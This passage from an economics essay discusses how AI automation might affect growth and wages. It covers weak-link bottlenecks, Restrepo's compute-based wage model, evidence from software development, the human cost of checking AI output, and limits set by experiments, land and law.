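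He also questions whether the relationships estimated from past data will still hold as AI spreads. If AI helps scientists find earlier results and choose better experiments, a given amount of research will produce more ideas than it used to. The model also treats all ideas alike, so it cannot represent AI research that makes AI better at AI research. And it assumes that either a person or a machine does each task, whereas AI might speed up the weak links by helping the people who do them, for example by making an electrician faster at the wiring she still does by hand.

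Another suggestion is to add "digital workers" as a third input that investment can increase. This may change less than it seems to, because machines in Jones and Tonetti's model can already replace people completely in any task where they are cheaper. A digital worker would appear in that model as a machine that suddenly became good at a great many tasks. The disagreement is over how many tasks machines will take over, and how soon. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

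Erdil and Besiroglu draw on forecasts that full automation would need at most about ten orders of magnitude more computation than the first economically important AI. Better chips, better software and more spending could close that gap in 30 to 40 years at the slowest. They add that automating the last tasks is worth the most, because those tasks hold back the rest of production. Growth could therefore look ordinary for years and then rise sharply, even if automation went at a steady pace.

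The case for a faster pace is strongest for computer work, where agents have made gains in months that used to take years. It is weaker for physical work, which needs a machine at every site. Such work includes tasks that Jones and Tonetti suggest people may keep for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

### Wages when compute can do everything

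Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, studies the end point of this process. He assumes that AI can do any work, including physical work, given enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. For physical work, "compute" includes the energy the machines use.

He divides work into bottleneck work and accessory work. Bottleneck work must increase for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, moving goods and doing science. Accessory work can stay fixed while everything else grows, and he suggests that it may include crafts, live performance and fine dining.

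If AI did some bottleneck tasks while people did the others, the human part would stay the same size as the AI part grew. An extra chip would then be worth more on the human part, so firms would move chips there. This continues until machines do at least some of every bottleneck task. People can still work alongside them, but the economy no longer has to wait for them. With one kind of worker, output becomes

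Y = A × (Q + c × H)

where Q is the amount of compute, H is the number of workers, c is the compute needed to do one worker's job, and A is what a unit of compute produces. People and compute are now added together, so people are just another source of the same thing.

In a hypothetical economy with 1,000 workers and 1,000 chips, where one chip can replace one worker, output equals what 2,000 chips would produce, and workers earn half of it. When the number of chips reaches 99,000, output is fifty times as large, but each worker earns the same as before because a worker still does only the work of one chip. Labour's share of income has fallen from 50 percent to 1 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero as more chips are added.

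People in accessory work keep their jobs because they earn less than the value of the compute that could replace them. Their wages do not rise with output.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI, even though they would stop growing. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they could go on producing what people produce today. In a competitive market, their move could not raise total output, so they must earn at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it. Individual workers could still lose. Restrepo notes that the argument also fails if AI uses up some limited resource that workers need. Land is an obvious candidate, since a data centre's owner might outbid a farmer for a field, and farmers in the zone could then no longer produce what they do today.

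The path to this state depends on what is scarce along the way. If AI can do most things but chips are scarce, firms automate work gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least compute, and total wages do not fall. If chips are plentiful and each new ability arrives suddenly, wages in one occupation can drop abruptly. Workers whose jobs are hardest to automate would earn unusually high wages for a while, then lose them.

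A weak link can already raise pay in this way. Jones notes that there are more radiologists now than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, and that they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, and faster reading makes the other parts more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for a job such as driving for Uber, where one system could take over every task.

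In Restrepo's model, growth does not explode even when AI does all the science. If ideas get harder to find at the rate that Erdil and Besiroglu use, scientific progress would make output grow about a third faster than compute. But Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, while in Erdil and Besiroglu's model a richer economy can build chips faster. Much of the disagreement between the two models comes from this difference, which concerns chip factories and power stations more than AI.

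### Physical work that machines might never do

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* changes one assumption, supposing that some essential physical tasks can't be automated with any amount of compute. People then remain necessary, and labour keeps a fixed share of income, which is one half if thinking work and physical work are weighted equally.

That result depends on σ being exactly 1. With a lower σ, labour would receive nearly all income, because thinking work would become so plentiful that it was almost worthless, and people who could do the remaining tasks could demand very high wages. The long-run division of income is therefore extremely sensitive to assumptions that nobody can yet test.

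| Assumption | Labour's share in the long run |
|---|---|
| Machines can do every essential task (Restrepo; Jones and Tonetti) | falls to zero |
| Some essential physical tasks always need people, σ = 1 (*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*) | stays fixed, for example at one half |
| People always keep 3% of tasks, σ = 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | rises to nearly 100% |
| The human share of tasks shrinks but never reaches zero (Jones and Tonetti) | stays at about 64% |

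Physical work could still limit output if some essential tasks stay very expensive to automate for a long time. This is more plausible than the claim that no machine could ever do them, since human bodies do all of them now. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* gives a numerical example which assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much compute as thinking work. In this example, machines take over thinking work after about 11.5 years and physical work about 80 years after that.

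The 80-year figure comes mostly from assuming that compute grows by about 22 percent a year. At the 3.3-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2022, the same gap would close in under 14 years. That pace can't last for long, but the example shows how much the estimate depends on the growth rate. The factor of ten million is also very uncertain, and robots need hands as well as compute.

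### More code and fewer extra products

Programming gives the best early test of weak links because AI has increased output in one part of the work much more than in others. A study by He and colleagues found that pull requests, the sets of code changes that programmers submit for review, reached 2.09 times their baseline. A pull request is only one step towards a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

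As a rough estimate, if σ is one half in the weak-link formula, a 2.8-fold rise in coding and a 1.3-fold rise in releases would imply that coding makes up about 36 percent of the cost of a release. The rest would be deciding what to build, testing it, fixing it and getting people to agree. Even unlimited coding would then raise releases by only about 56 percent.

This calculation uses 180 percent, the top of a range. If coding rose less, the same 30 percent would imply that coding is a larger part of the cost and that releases could rise further. Releases may also have become bigger, which a count would miss. Some of the gap may close as firms reorganise. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until their owners redesigned the buildings, which took decades.

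The downloads suggest a different limit, which is demand. Users have limited time, and someone who has one calendar app rarely needs another. Firms could instead make software that wasn't worth writing before, such as a program for a single shop. Such software would be valuable but add few downloads, so download counts may understate the benefit.

### The people who check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that once AI can do most work, the scarcest resource will be people's ability to check that work. The cost of automating a task falls as compute gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly, because a person has limited time and needs experience to notice errors. They think this explains why chatbots and image generators spread first, since a user can judge a picture in seconds.

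Suppose an AI does a piece of work that would take a person eight hours, and an expert needs 48 minutes to check it. In an eight-hour day, one expert can approve at most ten such pieces, ten times what a person could produce alone, however many copies of the AI the firm buys. If better tools cut the check to five minutes, the limit rises to 96 pieces a day. As long as checking limits output, a firm gains more from faster checking than from cheaper AI.

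Catalini and colleagues sort work by the cost of automating it and the cost of checking it. Machines safely take over work that is cheap to automate and check, while people keep work that is affordable to check but too expensive to automate. The danger comes from work that machines can do cheaply but people cannot afford to check. A company that releases such work unchecked saves money immediately, while customers and others may bear much of the harm when mistakes are discovered years later. Competition then pushes firms to check too little, and measured output can rise even though much of it is worthless.

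The supply of people who can check AI's work will probably shrink. People learn to recognise bad work by doing simple work, so a firm that gives all its simple work to AI trains fewer future experts. Hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI has dropped, which would be an early sign of this if AI is the cause. Experts also erode their own advantage whenever they write down what they know, because developers can train AI on it.

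This is a theory, and Catalini and colleagues probably make checking sound like a more fixed limit than it is. When AI copies translated Bun, for example, existing tests did most of the checking. A computer can also check a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language, however long the proof took to find. A firm can inspect a random sample of the work, or buy insurance and pay for the occasional mistake, as shops do with theft. AI can also check AI's work, although copies of the same model tend to miss the same errors.

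These methods work where someone can state what a correct result looks like and where a single mistake does little harm. They are poorly suited to judging whether a merger is wise, which nobody can write a test for, or to checking bridge designs, where one error missed by random sampling could be disastrous. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case where distrust of AI leaves people in charge of 25 percent of tasks. With σ at one third, their formula allows output to grow at most eightfold, even if workers can move freely to those tasks. Over 30 years, that is about 7 percent a year, far below their threshold for explosive growth but still more than twice the usual rate.

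### Experiments, land and materials

Some steps take a fixed amount of time however much AI labour is available. Engineers commonly test concrete 28 days after pouring it. A trial to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years. If a new drug takes ten years to develop, seven of them in trials on patients, an AI that did everything else instantly would only cut the total to seven years.

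More AI scientists can still make more progress in each year spent waiting for results. They can choose better drugs to test, so fewer trials fail, and run more trials in parallel. In some fields, simulations can replace part of the experiment. But Restrepo's equation for scientific progress includes only scientists and compute, not waiting time, so it probably overstates how fast science could speed up in the first few years. Experiments in AI research are shorter, but they use chips that could otherwise serve customers.

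Land and energy set a more distant limit. Erdil and Besiroglu note that sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that towns and buildings cover about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If land use rose in proportion to output, output could grow about 67-fold before the land ran out. At 30 percent growth a year, that would take 16 years.

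The comparison counts farmland, forests and private gardens as available, so the practical limit would come sooner. Prices would rise before output reached that limit, and better technology would reduce the land and energy needed per unit of output. But the total doesn't show shortages of particular inputs. A country with plenty of sunlight may have too little copper to carry the electricity, and opening a mine commonly takes more than a decade.

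The pace of building seems a more immediate obstacle. China's economy grew about 10 percent a year for long periods and up to 15 percent in single years, so 30 percent growth would be double the best recent record. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help enough to make this possible. They first estimated a 40 percent chance that some resource would block explosive growth, crudely extrapolating from how often new obstacles have appeared in economic history. They lowered that estimate after examining land, energy and capital separately. The slow growth of robot production suggests that they may have lowered it too far.

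### Work that law or custom reserves for people

Governments could also limit AI directly. Erdil and Besiroglu describe laws that restrict the training of large models, stop developers from using copyrighted data, or require human supervision in courts and hospitals. They doubt that such laws would hold growth back for decades, because any country that dropped them would gain so much. Britain tried to keep its industrial machines and skilled workers at home from the 1780s to the 1840s, but people smuggled out the machines and blueprints, and Britain eventually gave up.

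That example shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading abroad. Domestic rules about who may do a job can last much longer, because the people who benefit from them vote and organise. Many countries have for generations restricted who may practise law or sell medicines, even when neighbouring countries had cheaper arrangements.

A rule that requires human involvement limits output more when the person must spend longer on each case. If a doctor only has to sign prescriptions written by an AI, she can sign hundreds a day. If the law requires her to examine every patient, the number of doctors limits the number of patients, as it does now. The effect also depends on who uses the service. A rule that only people may play professional football has almost no effect on the rest of the economy, but if only human judges can settle contract disputes, every firm that signs contracts may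 have to wait for one.

Customers may want a person even where the law does not require one. Restrepo is sceptical that this would last. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI knew them perfectly, never tired and was available at any hour, or would keep a sick child from the best medical care because it lacked a human touch. He thinks AI can make up for the missing human touch with more compute. That seems right when people mainly want to get better, but it does not work for what Korinek and Suh call nostalgic jobs, such as a priest's.

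Demand for work that only people can do, such as performing at concerts or waiting tables, could change Restrepo's conclusion about wages. As people get richer, they may spend a growing share of their income on this work because everything else has become cheap. The work would then be a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition, since its price would keep rising and no amount of compute could replace it. Labour's share of income would not fall to zero. But if people wanted the same number of concerts and restaurant meals however rich they became, performers and waiters would keep their jobs while their wages stood still.
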